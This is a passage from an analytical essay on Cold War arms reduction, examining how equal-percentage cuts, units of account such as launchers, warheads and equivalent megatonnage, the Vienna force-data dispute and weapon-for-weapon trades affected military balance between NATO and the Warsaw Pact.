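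The model measures how much ground the attacker takes and holds. With the forces of 1988, when the East could bring roughly 70,000 armoured vehicles or their equivalent in infantry against NATO's 43,000, the attacker gained 72 kilometres. At the equal limits set by the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the gain fell to 31 kilometres. When both sides then halved their forces, it rose to 54 kilometres, although the ratio was still one to one. At a quarter of the treaty limits, it fell slightly to 52 kilometres because the attacker had too few troops left to hold what it took.

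The halving does not favour a particular state, since either could be the attacker. It would pass Principle 5's test of relative strength but make both sides less secure, and the side more willing to attack would benefit.

These results assume that the defender adapts by holding more troops in reserve and spreading the rest over a greater depth. When Biddle and colleagues kept the defender in a shallow line, its defence collapsed once it had fewer than about 40,000 vehicles. They tested their equations against a more detailed simulation rather than real wars, so the distances are rough.

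Conetta and Knight also thought a different defence could lower the number of troops needed. They described a fixed net of light infantry, about half of them reservists, supported by a small armoured force. An American corps could then use 11 mobile battalions instead of 27, if 33 West German infantry battalions held the ground around them.

### Distance and the edge of the map

Suppose A and B each have 500,000 soldiers at the front and each sends 100,000 home. They are still equal at 400,000. But if A's soldiers can return in three weeks and B's need four months, A will outnumber B 5 to 4 for most of a crisis.

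The Soviet Union could send troops to Central Europe overland, while the United States was 3,200 miles away. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* argued that troop cuts would therefore harm NATO more than the Warsaw Pact. The CIA's *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions Between NATO and the Warsaw Pact* (1970) estimated that the East could assemble its full force against the central region in about three weeks. American reserve divisions would not begin to arrive until at least 120 days after mobilisation.

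The ocean caused only part of that delay. The reserve divisions needed 14 weeks to recall, equip and train their men before they could start to deploy. The effect of a withdrawal therefore depended on what happened to the troops after they left Europe as well as on the distance. NATO would lose a division for months if the United States brought it home and disbanded it. The men could return sooner if the United States kept the division ready and stored its equipment in Germany, but the stores would be vulnerable to attack.

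A treaty can make some allowance for distance. Dean proposed exempting some American aircraft from the cuts, partly because reinforcing Europe across the Atlantic is difficult. The Soviet institute's plan, presented at the same seminar, included no such allowance.

The size of a fair cut also depends on where the treaty area ends. The CIA counted 820,000 Eastern troops against 750,000 Western ones in the central region, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. NATO's *Report on the Study of Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1970) included the three western military districts of the Soviet Union and counted 1.4 million against 730,000, or 1.9 to 1. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the wider area includes hundreds of thousands more Soviet troops who could reinforce the front. If a treaty covered only the central region, an equal-percentage cut would not reduce their numbers.

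Troops who leave the treaty area may also become a threat elsewhere. NATO (1972) studied cases in which the Soviet Union withdrew forces from Central Europe and moved between one and three divisions towards the alliance's flanks. This might make the centre safer but increase the risk to the flanks.

### States that are not reducing

Suppose that a third country, C, has 100 missiles and has not joined the treaty. At the start, A has ten times as many missiles as C, and B has twice as many. After A and B both cut by 90 per cent, A only equals C, and C has five times as many missiles as B. C could then aim five at each of B's 20, just as A could. Principle 5 forbids an advantage for any state, so the schedule violates it even if A and B are satisfied with each other's cuts.

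The American government worried about this in the 1960s because China had a very large army and took no part in the Geneva talks. In November 1962 Foster (1962), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, advised Kennedy to keep defending the 30 per cent cut as fair. He added that the government would study larger reductions, especially how they would affect the American position towards Communist China. China did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the main concern would have been its conventional forces and the American nuclear lead that offset them.

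Allies outside an agreement can matter just as much. The CIA thought that NATO would gain an immediate advantage if the cuts left out French forces, which made up 10 per cent of the alliance's potential forward combat strength. In Biddle and colleagues' model, the Soviet gain at the treaty limits fell from 31 kilometres to 3 when Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria stayed neutral. Halving both sides' forces had a smaller effect. A schedule balanced between two alliances can therefore become unbalanced when a member leaves, even if everyone makes the agreed cuts.

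### When surpluses make cuts safe

A supporter of early cuts can reply that both sides have far more weapons than they need, so the first reductions will do no harm. Some evidence supports this. The CIA judged that proportional cuts of up to 10 per cent might not change what either side could do in Central Europe. Foster proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each destroy 30 medium bombers a month for two years, or 720 each. The United States already planned to phase out its medium bombers, so it would have given up little that it meant to keep.

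But equal percentage cuts are harmless only until one side has used up its surplus, and the two sides may have surpluses of very different sizes. In the earlier example, A has 1,000 missiles and B has 200. If B needs 5 survivors to deter an attack, and A aims five missiles at each of B's, B must start with at least 160. Its surplus is 40 missiles, or 20 per cent of its force, so a 30 per cent cut would leave it with too few, while A could make the same cut and still have a surplus.

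A's surplus also causes B's weakness, because the extra missiles let A aim five at each target. If A cuts to 600 and B keeps all 200, A can aim only three at each, and 25 of B's missiles survive. If B attacks first, A still has about 500. The argument from surpluses is therefore a good argument for having the side with more to spare make most of the first-stage cuts, but a poor one for equal percentages.

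Planners found it harder to estimate the surplus in ground forces. The CIA thought reductions tended to favour the attacker, who could choose where to concentrate, and that tanks mattered more than men. It could not say with any confidence how large a cut would be unacceptable, and suggested a freeze might be better for NATO than an uncertain reduction.

Two months later, in October 1970, NATO's working group switched from testing percentage cuts to working out the smallest force NATO needed, and from that the largest force the East could be allowed to keep. The group thought a ratio of 2 to 1 in the East's favour might be tolerable, since NATO had lived with worse under the protection of American nuclear weapons. If NATO had kept its 6,000 tanks, for example, the East could have kept 12,000 of its 22,000. But the group had not yet worked out NATO's minimum, and it said it could not judge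 how useful the new approach would be.

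## Finding a common unit for unlike weapons

NATO's planners could at least compare tanks with tanks. A schedule for whole arsenals also has to compare bombers with missiles, and missiles that carry one warhead with missiles that carry ten. To total what each side has given up, negotiators need a unit of account, a common measure for different weapons. Every unit they tried left something out, usually to one side's advantage.

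### Cutting each type separately

The simplest approach is to avoid comparing unlike weapons, and the American outline of 1962 largely did so. The text that Stevenson sent to the General Assembly sorts weapons into ten categories by features that an inspector can measure: empty weight for aircraft, range for most missiles, calibre for guns and displacement for ships. The heaviest category covers combat aircraft of 40,000 kilograms or more and missiles with a range of at least 5,000 kilometres. It also includes submarine-launched missiles with a range of only 300 kilometres, presumably because a submarine can sail close to its target.

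Within that category, the United States would have declared weapons such as the B-52 bomber and the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles as separate types, so nobody would have had to decide how many Atlas missiles a B-52 was worth. The 30 per cent cut excluded combat aircraft lighter than 2,500 kilograms, guns under 100 millimetres and ships under 400 tons, so a country that relied on light weapons would have lost less than one that relied on heavy ones.

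Unlike weapons again had to be compared when a country built new ones, because it had to destroy an extra weapon for each one it built, and the extra weapon could be of a different type in the same category. Suppose a country has 100 missiles of one megaton each (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT) and must cut to 90 in the first year. It builds five new missiles of ten megatons each and scraps 15 old ones, which leaves 85 old and five new. It has met its quota, but its total explosive power has risen from 100 megatons to 135.

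The outline closed this gap for the larger aircraft and missiles by requiring the same 10 per cent cut each year in "destructive capability" as in numbers. It does not say whether destructive capability is measured in megatons, but if it is, the country must come down to 90 megatons and can keep only 40 of its old missiles beside the five new ones. The outline has no such rule for tanks, guns or small aircraft, so a country with a good tank factory could have replaced old tanks with much better ones while its numbers fell on schedule.

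The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already objected to sorting weapons in this way in late 1961, when they attacked a plan from William Foster's panel that defined "strategic" delivery vehicles by the range of missiles and the empty weight of aircraft. They argued that no definition would work, because most vehicles that can carry a nuclear weapon are potentially strategic. A light fighter-bomber, for instance, can reach an enemy city if its base is near enough. Rockets for space exploration posed a similar problem, because a government could describe them as peaceful while keeping some ready to fire and hiding nuclear warheads for them nearby. The Joint Chiefs thought negotiators would have to name specific vehicles within agreed categories, which is close to what the American outline did six months later.

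This problem came up again in October 1985, when the Soviet Union proposed that both sides halve their strategic weapons. It defined a strategic weapon as any nuclear delivery system that could strike the other side's territory. By that definition the United States had 3,364 systems and the Soviet Union 2,504, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986). Carrier aircraft, aircraft in Europe and medium-range missiles made up 1,149 of the American total. Without them the United States had 2,215 systems, fewer than the Soviet Union.

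The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that opposed the Soviet plan, calculated that if the United States kept all 1,149 of its shorter-range systems, it could have only 531 intercontinental ones, against 1,250 for the Soviet Union. About 2,000 Soviet missiles and aircraft that threatened Western Europe would not count, because they could not reach the United States. The Soviet Union argued that a warhead launched from West Germany does as much damage to a Soviet city as one launched from Montana. Both arguments are reasonable, but the United States gave weight to the safety of its allies, while the Soviet Union considered only the two countries' own territory.

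### Launchers and throw-weight

In another example, country A has 100 missiles, each with ten warheads of 0.1 megatons, and country B has 150 missiles, each with a single warhead of five megatons.

B leads by 150 to 100 in launchers. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, used this unit. It froze the number of long-range ballistic missile silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. The Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers, including some under construction, and the United States had 1,054. American officials could accept the lower figure partly because the agreement did not cover bombers, in which the United States led, and because the country had begun to put several warheads on each missile.

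A launcher count favours the side that puts more warheads on each launcher. Under a common ceiling of 100, B would scrap 50 missiles and A none, and A would still have ten times as many warheads. Counting launchers also gives both sides a reason to replace single warheads with multiple ones. The Joint Chiefs had warned of something like this, saying that a limit on delivery vehicles might start a "quality race".

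American critics of launcher counts wanted to limit throw-weight, the total weight that a missile can send towards its targets, including its warheads and the equipment that aims them. Throw-weight measures a force's potential strength as well as its current strength. If B's five-megaton warhead weighs as much as ten of A's small ones, B could switch to small warheads and have 1,500 of them without building any more missiles.

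The Soviet Union had much larger missiles than the United States. In 1986 the Heritage Foundation put Soviet throw-weight at 11.9 million pounds (5.4 million kilograms) and American throw-weight at 4.4 million pounds (2 million kilograms), a ratio of 2.7 to 1. In November 1985 the United States had proposed that the Soviet Union cut its total roughly in half, to about 3 million kilograms. The American total was already below that level.

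But the United States had chosen lighter missiles. According to the same paper, it had reduced the throw-weight of its nuclear forces by nearly 75 per cent since the 1960s while fielding more advanced weapons. It tested the Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but deployed it with three, because seven would each have had to be too small. A Soviet negotiator could fairly ask why his country should be penalized for an American design decision. Throw-weight also leaves out bombers and does not measure accuracy.

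### Counting warheads

A has 1,000 warheads to B's 150, which matters a great deal in a surprise attack. Assume again that each warhead destroys its target half the time. A can aim six warheads at each of B's missiles, and about two of the 150 survive. B can aim one warhead at each of A's missiles and a second at half of them, and about 38 survive, carrying 380 warheads. The Heritage Foundation made the same kind of calculation for the real forces. The Soviet Union could aim six missile warheads at each of the 1,030 American land-based missiles, when experts thought two were enough to destroy a missile in its silo.

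Warheads are harder to count than launchers because satellite images cannot show what is inside the nose of a missile. Negotiators therefore agreed on a number of warheads for each type of missile and counted every missile of that type as carrying that number, a method called attribution. The American MX, for example, counted as ten warheads and the Minuteman III as three. A government that removed warheads from its missiles got no credit unless the treaty provided for it.

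Bombers caused a longer argument. In 1985 the Soviet Union wanted a ceiling of 6,000 "nuclear charges" on each side, a term that included the bombs and short-range missiles on aircraft. The United States wanted a ceiling of 4,500 warheads on missiles, with separate limits of 350 bombers and 1,500 air-launched cruise missiles.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, or START I, adopted the ceiling of 6,000 warheads but counted fewer warheads for bombers than they could carry. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, whatever its load. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten but could carry up to 20, while a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These rates applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers with such missiles. Above those numbers, the full load counted.

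Suppose the United States has 100 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each and another 100 with 16 bombs each. These bombers carry 3,600 weapons, but only 1,100 count towards the ceiling. Both countries could use this counting rule, but it helped the United States more because it had more heavy bombers.

Supporters of the discount argued that bombers take hours to arrive, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack. Bombers also had to fly past Soviet air defences, which the treaty did not limit. In 1986 the Heritage Foundation counted more than 12,000 surface-to-air missiles and 2,500 interceptor aircraft in those defences. The discount makes sense if military advantage means the ability to strike first and escape retaliation, but less so if the worry is the total destruction in a long war, because a bomb that gets through does the same damage whether it arrives in 30 minutes or ten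 hours.

New START, the treaty that followed in 2010, replaced the attributed numbers for missiles with the actual number of warheads on each deployed missile, which inspectors could check. It still used an attributed number for heavy bombers, counting each as one warhead.

### Equivalent megatonnage

A warhead count treats A's 0.1-megaton weapon and B's five-megaton weapon as equal. Adding up the megatons instead overstates B's destructive power. B has 750 megatons and A has 100, but B could not destroy seven and a half times as much.

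A large explosion wastes much of its energy on places that a smaller one would have destroyed. The pressure of a blast depends on its energy and the volume it has spread through. Eight times the energy produces the same pressure throughout eight times the volume, but a sphere with eight times the volume has only twice the radius. The radius of destruction therefore grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius, so an eight-megaton warhead destroys four times the area of a one-megaton warhead.

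Equivalent megatonnage uses this relationship. For *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each, it is *N* × *Y*^(2/3), where the exponent combines the cube root for the radius with the square for the area. Each of A's warheads counts as 0.215 and each of B's as 2.92. The totals are about 215 for A and 439 for B, so B leads by roughly two to one.

The choice of unit determines which side is ahead and which must disarm. The last column shows what would happen if both sides agreed to a ceiling at the lower side's level.

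| Unit | A | B | Effect of the common ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 150 | B gives up 50 missiles |
| Warheads | 1,000 | 150 | A gives up 85 missiles |
| Megatons | 100 | 750 | B gives up 130 missiles |
| Equivalent megatonnage | 215 | 439 | B gives up 77 missiles |

The same choice would have affected the American outline's rule on destructive capability. In the earlier example, a country could keep 40 old missiles beside its five new ones if it measured by megatons, or 66 if it measured by equivalent megatonnage.

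Equivalent megatonnage suits large, soft targets such as cities, but even there it can exaggerate the value of big warheads, because a five-megaton explosion may cover a whole city and a good deal of farmland. Some analysts therefore use the square root for yields above one megaton, which lowers B's total from 439 to 335.

Accuracy matters more than yield against missiles in concrete silos. An American study of the two strategic forces, held by the National Security Archive (1976), charts lethal area, a missile "K factor" and an index for attacks on land-based missiles. The K factor is usually *Y*^(2/3) divided by the square of a warhead's typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance multiplies it by four, while doubling the yield multiplies it by only 1.6. If A's warheads typically land within 200 metres of their targets and B's within 1,000 metres, A's total K factor is twelve times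 B's.

A treaty could hardly use the K factor as its unit. Inspectors can measure a missile's length, but they would have to trust the owner about its accuracy, which a new guidance system can change without visible signs.

### Scoring an army

On land, the size of one side's lead depends on what is counted. In Central Europe the CIA (1976) counted 790,000 men, 25 divisions and 9,000 tanks for NATO and 950,000 men, 58 divisions and 18,400 tanks for the Warsaw Pact. The Pact was ahead by 1.2 to 1 in men, 2.0 to 1 in tanks and 2.3 to 1 in divisions. The ratio of divisions is the most misleading, because NATO had almost twice as many men per division.

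In the early 1970s the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency devised a score meant to put all this into one number. The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017) describes it as one of several attempts at a problem the Army has long known about. Experts gave every weapon an effectiveness index that compared it with others of its kind, so a new tank might rate 1.3 against 1.0 for an older one. They also gave each category a weight that compared tanks with artillery, helicopters, rifles and so on. To score a division, an analyst multiplies the number of each weapon by its index and its category weight, and adds up the results. The analyst then divides this total by the score of a standard American armoured division to get the number of armoured division equivalents. If the standard division scores 80,000 points, a division with 60,000 points is 0.75 of an equivalent.

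In close cases, the choice of weights determines which state leads. Suppose A has 300 tanks and 100 guns, B has 200 tanks and 250 guns, and every weapon has an index of 1.0. If a tank is worth 100 points and a gun 60, A leads by 36,000 to 35,000. If a gun is worth 80, B leads by 40,000 to 38,000. B leads whenever a gun is worth more than two thirds of a tank, and experienced officers could easily disagree about whether it is.

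They could also both be right in different places, because tanks are worth more on a plain than in a city. A simple sum leaves out this difference and the way weapons depend on each other. Another thousand guns would add as many points to an army with no infantry to protect them as to an army that had it.

Some analysts tried to calculate the values of weapons instead of relying on a panel's opinions. William Holter, in *A Method for Determining Individual and Combined Weapons Effectiveness Measures*, took the values from a detailed computer simulation of American and Soviet forces fighting in Western Europe in about 1976. These values depend on the simulated battle, so different terrain or tactics could change them.

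Still, when the CIA (1977) compared the American system with a Soviet document it had obtained that rated the divisions of both alliances, the two methods were surprisingly alike. They were broadly similar in approach and gave nearly identical ratios of total strength in Central Europe. The two sides had come close to a common unit without negotiating one. This does not show that the scores were right, since both sides could have made the same mistakes, and neither had to give up any divisions because of them.

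New technology could quickly change a weapon's value. In the 1980s the Soviet army began to fit its tanks with armour that exploded outwards to disrupt an incoming missile. The Congressional Budget Office's June 1988 study of the balance in Europe cited the analyst Phillip Karber's view that this armour could make 95 per cent of NATO's infantry anti-tank missiles less effective. An older score would still have counted these missiles at full value. The US Army believed it could modify its missiles, which would have made the older score fair again.

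The same study estimated that weapons designed to hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front could improve NATO's force ratio by 11 per cent after 60 days, as much as adding five armoured divisions would. But the weapons were still in development and might not have worked, so a negotiator who accepted this figure would have been treating an untested system as equal to five real divisions.

The Congressional Budget Office also left air and naval forces out of its assessment because their interaction with armies is so hard to represent. It thought such comparisons could offer useful insights but made it nearly impossible to predict the outcome of a war. Earlier that year, Senator Carl Levin had looked at 13 factors separately instead of combining them, and found NATO equal or ahead in seven.

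Analysts have since adjusted the scores to fit later wars. *Quantifying Land Power*, a preprint on the wars between Russia and Ukraine, adds training, readiness and certain powerful weapons to the armoured division equivalent. It argues that Ukraine's cuts after 2010 left a measurable weakness that made Russia's 2014 operation in Crimea possible, and that about 3,000 American Javelin anti-tank missiles made an important difference by 2022. Both claims may be true, but it is much easier to choose the right weights after a war than while negotiating before one.

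### The Vienna figures

NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 without agreeing on how many soldiers the East had in Central Europe, even though soldiers should be easier to count than fighting power.

The two sides disagreed about the terms of the comparison from the beginning. Baroch records that Soviet delegates objected so strongly to "balanced" in the title of the talks that the West dropped it. The delegates insisted on "equal security" instead, although Principle 5 includes both balance and equal security. They also kept Hungary, and the roughly 40,000 Soviet troops there, out of the reduction area.

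The West estimated that the East had 925,000 ground troops and the West had 777,000. The East did not answer this estimate until June 1976, when it reported having 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel. NATO then raised its estimate of Eastern ground troops to more than 960,000, over 150,000 more than the East had reported. The two sides' figures for Eastern air force personnel differed by only 17,700.

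Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, shows how the gap affected the cuts needed to reach a common ceiling of 700,000 men. By Western figures, the East would have had to remove more than 260,000 men, nearly three times NATO's cut of 91,000. By Eastern figures, it would have had to remove 105,000, only slightly more than NATO. In June 1978 the East accepted the ceiling on condition that the West accepted Eastern figures. The East had conceded the principle of equal levels, but its own figures would have made the concession small.

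The two sides may have been counting different people. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone whose job normally belonged to ground forces. A uniformed soldier in a building unit, for example, might count under the Western rule but not the Eastern one. When both sides divided their totals into smaller groups in March 1978, the largest differences were in the Soviet and Polish forces.

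NATO asked for figures for each division so that it could find the cause of the gap. The East refused, saying that the West wanted intelligence about how Eastern forces were organised and could not promise that the next figures would settle the matter. It also argued that the two sides were already about equal and could make their cuts without agreed data. This reasoning was circular, because the claim of equality rested on the disputed figures. New Eastern figures for January 1980 left a gap of about the same size.

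Western estimates were less certain than NATO's position suggested. In July 1973, three months before the talks opened, the CIA raised its count of Soviet ground troops in the area from 390,000 to about 460,000, a change almost half as large as the later dispute. A joint estimate by the CIA (1974) and the Defense Intelligence Agency added about 500 Soviet tanks, because more divisions had received extra tanks than analysts had assumed. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London counted 871,000 Eastern troops and 719,000 Western ones, about 55,000 fewer on each side than the official Western figures. The difference between the alliances was about 150,000 men in both sets of figures.

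Hansard's *Warsaw Pact Central Front Forces* records a British minister still complaining in October 1988 that the Warsaw Pact had not published proper data. By then Soviet policy was changing. In July, according to the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that their figures must be exact, because the West already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. If they published too little or too much, he said, the West would expose them as liars. He also said that the Pact had 30,000 more tanks, but that NATO's were better and that American helicopters and anti-tank weapons offset the difference. He complained that the Americans put quantity first.

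Yazov was partly sincere. Bluth, who used newly opened Eastern archives, finds that Soviet military leaders thought the conventional balance was shifting in the West's favour during the 1980s. He also finds that the East used the Vienna talks to try to preserve its own advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. Both sides could feel that they were falling behind, the West in numbers and the East in quality.

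The Pact finally published its totals on 30 January 1989. It claimed 59,500 tanks, compared with NATO's estimate of 51,500, and 71,600 artillery pieces, compared with NATO's estimate of 43,400, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. A government hiding its strength would not have claimed more guns than its rival suspected, so the two sides were probably using different definitions. Western experts also disagreed with each other. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* noted in November 1988 that NATO credited the Pact with more troops, while the London institute counted 2.34 million for NATO and 2.14 million for the Pact.

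American and Soviet experts who met in Moscow in September 1988 wanted to exchange data before the next talks began, to avoid repeating the Vienna experience. But a government that gave figures for its interceptor aircraft, for example, might seem to be offering to cut them. According to the Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies, Stanley Resor, who had led the American delegation in Vienna, suggested that each side name the weapons it wanted to discuss and that both supply figures for everything on either list, without promising to reduce any of it. The experts still disagreed about what to count. Soviet officials claimed that NATO had 1,400 more strike aircraft, and the Americans answered that this lead disappeared if Soviet interceptors were counted too.

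The CFE treaty of 1990 set separate limits for tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, rather than using weighted scores or troop numbers. It defined a tank by features such as its weight and the calibre of its gun, much as the Americans had sorted aircraft and artillery in 1962. Troop limits came in 1992 in a separate political agreement, in which each government proposed its own number.

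## Trading one kind of weapon for another

The CFE treaty set separate limits for each kind of weapon, so its negotiators did not have to decide how many artillery pieces a tank was worth. Two states with different strengths may prefer to trade across such limits, with one scrapping extra missiles and the other extra tanks. They do not need to agree on how many tanks a missile is worth, because each can accept the terms for its own reasons.

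### Unequal percentages

Suppose state A has 1,000 missiles and 10,000 tanks, and state B has 500 missiles and 20,000 tanks. After a uniform cut of 30 per cent, A still has twice as many missiles as B, and B still has twice as many tanks as A. If A instead cuts its missiles by 40 per cent and its tanks by 20 per cent, while B does the reverse, A has 600 missiles and 8,000 tanks and B has 400 missiles and 12,000 tanks. Each state's lead has shrunk from 2:1 to 1.5:1.

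The American government considered a trade like this in November 1962, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. Foster told Kennedy that Gromyko's September proposal for a nuclear umbrella implied a larger percentage cut in strategic vehicles for the United States than for the Soviet Union. He recommended asking whether Moscow would accept larger percentage cuts than Washington in medium-range missiles, tanks and artillery, since the Soviet Union had more of them. Until the United States knew the answer, he advised, it should not consider even "a modest difference in the percentages". Under his plan, American diplomats would ask in private and would not suggest any numbers.

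Kennedy approved the memorandum with a restriction. Carl Kaysen, one of his advisers, told Foster that on this point it went "no further than inviting exploration" of whether Moscow would bargain seriously on anything other than a uniform cut. So the diplomats could ask about a trade but not offer one. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal which leads it was willing to give up before it knew what the United States would offer in return.

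Foster made a small concession on the issue Zorin had raised in 1961. He proposed that the United States agree to discuss closing some bases in the first stage, wherever they were, if this followed from the cuts in forces. He expected little from the whole package and told Kennedy it would "certainly not produce a disarmament agreement".

### Bombers and uranium

Foster's plan was more definite. Each side would destroy 720 medium bombers over two years, beginning perhaps on 1 July 1963. The United States would fly 30 B-47s a month to a depot in a neutral country, and the Soviet Union would do the same with 30 of the bombers that NATO called Badgers. Destruction would start only after all 60 had arrived, and an agreed international group would verify it.

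The plan had practical advantages. Nobody had to compare a bomber with a missile or a tank, and inspectors did not have to enter either country. If one government stopped sending aircraft, the other could stop in the same month.

But a one-for-one exchange cuts both sides by the same amount, which favours the side that starts with more. When Foster's panel suggested an earlier version involving 30 medium bombers in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected Moscow to object that the United States already had more long-range aircraft and that the exchange would make the imbalance worse.

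They also expected Moscow to call the offer deceptive, because everyone knew that the United States had planned to retire its B-47s. But their own objection was that the Air Force had set aside that plan as the political situation worsened, so giving up the bombers would now weaken the United States. They also worried that the American public would think disarmament had begun and become less willing to support other defence efforts.

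By November 1962 the retirement was apparently planned again, since Foster told Kennedy that his plan would only speed it up. If both sides exchange weapons that they are about to discard, the military balance hardly changes, so the exchange easily satisfies Principle 5 but achieves little.

The uranium offers involved material that both sides wanted to keep. In August 1960 the United States proposed that each country transfer 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the form used in nuclear weapons, to peaceful purposes. Burr (2010), in *We can't go on the way we are*, a collection of declassified documents, reports a March 1962 American estimate that equal transfers would use up the Soviet stockpile first. That November Foster recommended offering to give up more than the Soviet Union, whose share would be 25,000 kilograms. The American figure in his memorandum is still classified, but by 1969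 the standing offer was a ratio of 60 to 40, which would have made the American share 37,500 kilograms.

Even a 60:40 ratio may not have been generous enough to the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961 that if both countries stopped production in mid-1963, the United States would have three times as much nuclear material. If the stocks were 300 and 100 tonnes, transfers of 60 and 40 tonnes would leave 240 and 60, increasing the American lead from 3:1 to 4:1. To keep the ratio the same, the United States would have had to give up 75 tonnes for every 25 from the Soviet Union.

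Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate in Geneva, asked Foster in February 1964 why his government should agree to stop production when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. Foster answered that the larger American transfer would make up for this. If the Joint Chiefs' estimate was right, the transfer would have made up for only part of the difference.

The gap between the two stockpiles then narrowed quickly, which made the offer fairer to the Soviet Union. With stocks of 150 and 100 tonnes, a 60 to 40 transfer would have left the ratio unchanged. But the narrowing gap also made American officials lose interest in the offer. Burr cites Glenn Seaborg of the Atomic Energy Commission, who wrote that stopping production had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all". In March 1969 President Nixon decided to keep the proposal on the table in Geneva but not to press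 it.

### Warheads for a tank army

In Vienna, NATO offered to reduce American nuclear weapons in exchange for a cut in Soviet tanks. Its 1973 plan had two phases. In the first, the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks from Central Europe, and the United States would withdraw 29,000 men. In the second, both alliances would reduce their ground troops to a common ceiling of 700,000.

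According to an American paper in the Ford Library, NATO asked for the withdrawal of a Soviet army because the East's lead came mainly from the Soviet troops stationed in Central Europe, who also provided most of its offensive power. The national forces of the Central European countries on each side were about the same size.

The first phase was close to an equal-percentage cut in soldiers, though it looks lopsided. Baroch cites estimates of 190,000 American and 430,000 Soviet troops in the area, so the United States would have withdrawn 15 per cent and the Soviet Union 16 per cent. The second phase was much less equal, and another paper in the Ford Library puts it at a further 157,000 men for the East and 48,000 for NATO. Together, the two phases would have brought both alliances down to the ceiling.

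The United States had nothing comparable to offer for the 1,700 tanks. In 1975 NATO therefore added 1,000 American nuclear warheads to its offer, along with nuclear-capable aircraft and Pershing missile launchers. Each alliance would have removed something the other feared, without either having to say how many tanks a warhead was worth.

The tanks were about 11 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's 16,000. On Baroch's figure of 6,000 tanks for NATO, the Eastern lead would have fallen from 2.7:1 to 2.4:1. NATO would have reduced the danger from Soviet tanks but still faced many more tanks than it had.

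The Soviet Union replied in February 1976. Brent Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told President Ford that the reply combined parts of NATO's nuclear offer with the East's usual plan for equal reductions. The first Soviet draft in Vienna had already covered nuclear and air forces as well as ground troops. Moscow therefore saw American nuclear cuts as part of a general reduction and saw no need to make a larger cut in tanks in return.

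The offer also came with the common ceiling, which would have required the East to remove almost three times as many men as NATO over the two phases. A Soviet government might have accepted the exchange of a tank army for warheads and still refused those cuts. Baroch concluded in 1977 that the bargaining had done "very little to bridge the gap". By then the two sides were also arguing over how many troops the East had.

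Members of an alliance can value the same weapon differently. Baroch thought the Soviet Union wanted American nuclear weapons out of Europe mainly to weaken the tie between the United States and its allies. If he was right, a warhead that the Pentagon could easily spare might have mattered a lot to West Germany.

### One side values, the other chooses

Parents often have one child cut a cake and the other choose a piece. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) explains that the children do not have to agree on what is valuable, because each judges the pieces by their own preferences. Eugene Singer, an economist at Princeton, applied this rule to weapons in *A bargaining model for disarmament negotiations* (1963). Singer thought that ordinary verbal bargaining could not handle thousands of classes of weapons.

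Stephen Salter, an engineer at the University of Edinburgh, worked out a fuller version in the early 1980s. Spencer (1985), in *New Proposal Would Cut Through Arms Asymmetries*, describes the steps. Each country lists all its nuclear weapons and divides 100 points among them according to how useful it thinks they are. The two countries agree on the size of the first cut, perhaps one point. Each then chooses which weapons the other must scrap, up to that limit. If a country had 25,000 warheads of equal value, a one-point cut would remove 250. Before the next round, both countries divide 100 points among the weapons they have left.

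The effect is easier to see with a ten-point cut and only missiles and tanks on the list. Suppose A gives its missiles 70 points and its tanks 30. B is more afraid of A's missiles, and would give them 90 points and the tanks 10. B therefore spends its ten points on missiles and removes a seventh of them. A has lost 10 per cent of its strength by its own values, but about 13 per cent (a seventh of 90) by B's.

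Suppose B gives the same values to its own weapons as A does, and A fears B's missiles just as much. A also removes a seventh of B's missiles. Each government believes it has lost 10 per cent and its rival has lost 13 per cent.

This does not depend on the numbers chosen. A and B have each spread 100 points over the same weapons, so on average each point A gives up is worth one point to B. B chooses the weapons worth most to it per point A gives up, so it gets at least one point for each. If the two governments agree exactly about every weapon, each sees an equal loss, and the more they disagree, the better the bargain looks to both.

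Salter expected a weapon's owner and its target to value it differently, in a way that would help disarmament. An accurate missile suited to a surprise attack frightens its target more than it reassures its owner, while a missile hidden in a submarine reassures its owner and poses less of a threat. The most dangerous weapons would therefore be eliminated first.

*A fresh start*, a March 1984 article in The Christian Science Monitor, reverses the roles. Each government distributes points among its rival's weapons, and the rival chooses which to scrap. In the example, A would have to give up weapons worth ten of B's points. It would choose missiles again, because it would lose less of its own strength for each of B's points. It would scrap a ninth of them, a loss of about 8 per cent by its own count and 10 per cent by B's.

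The article claims that repeated percentage cuts would bring the two arsenals closer to parity. Equal-percentage cuts do shrink the numerical gap between them, but they leave the ratio unchanged.

### Where the procedure can fail

Points add up correctly only if each weapon is useful on its own. Suppose A gives its air defence missiles 45 points and the radars that guide them 5. B can use 5 points to have the radars removed, which makes the missiles useless. A then loses 50 points' worth of defence from a 5-point cut.

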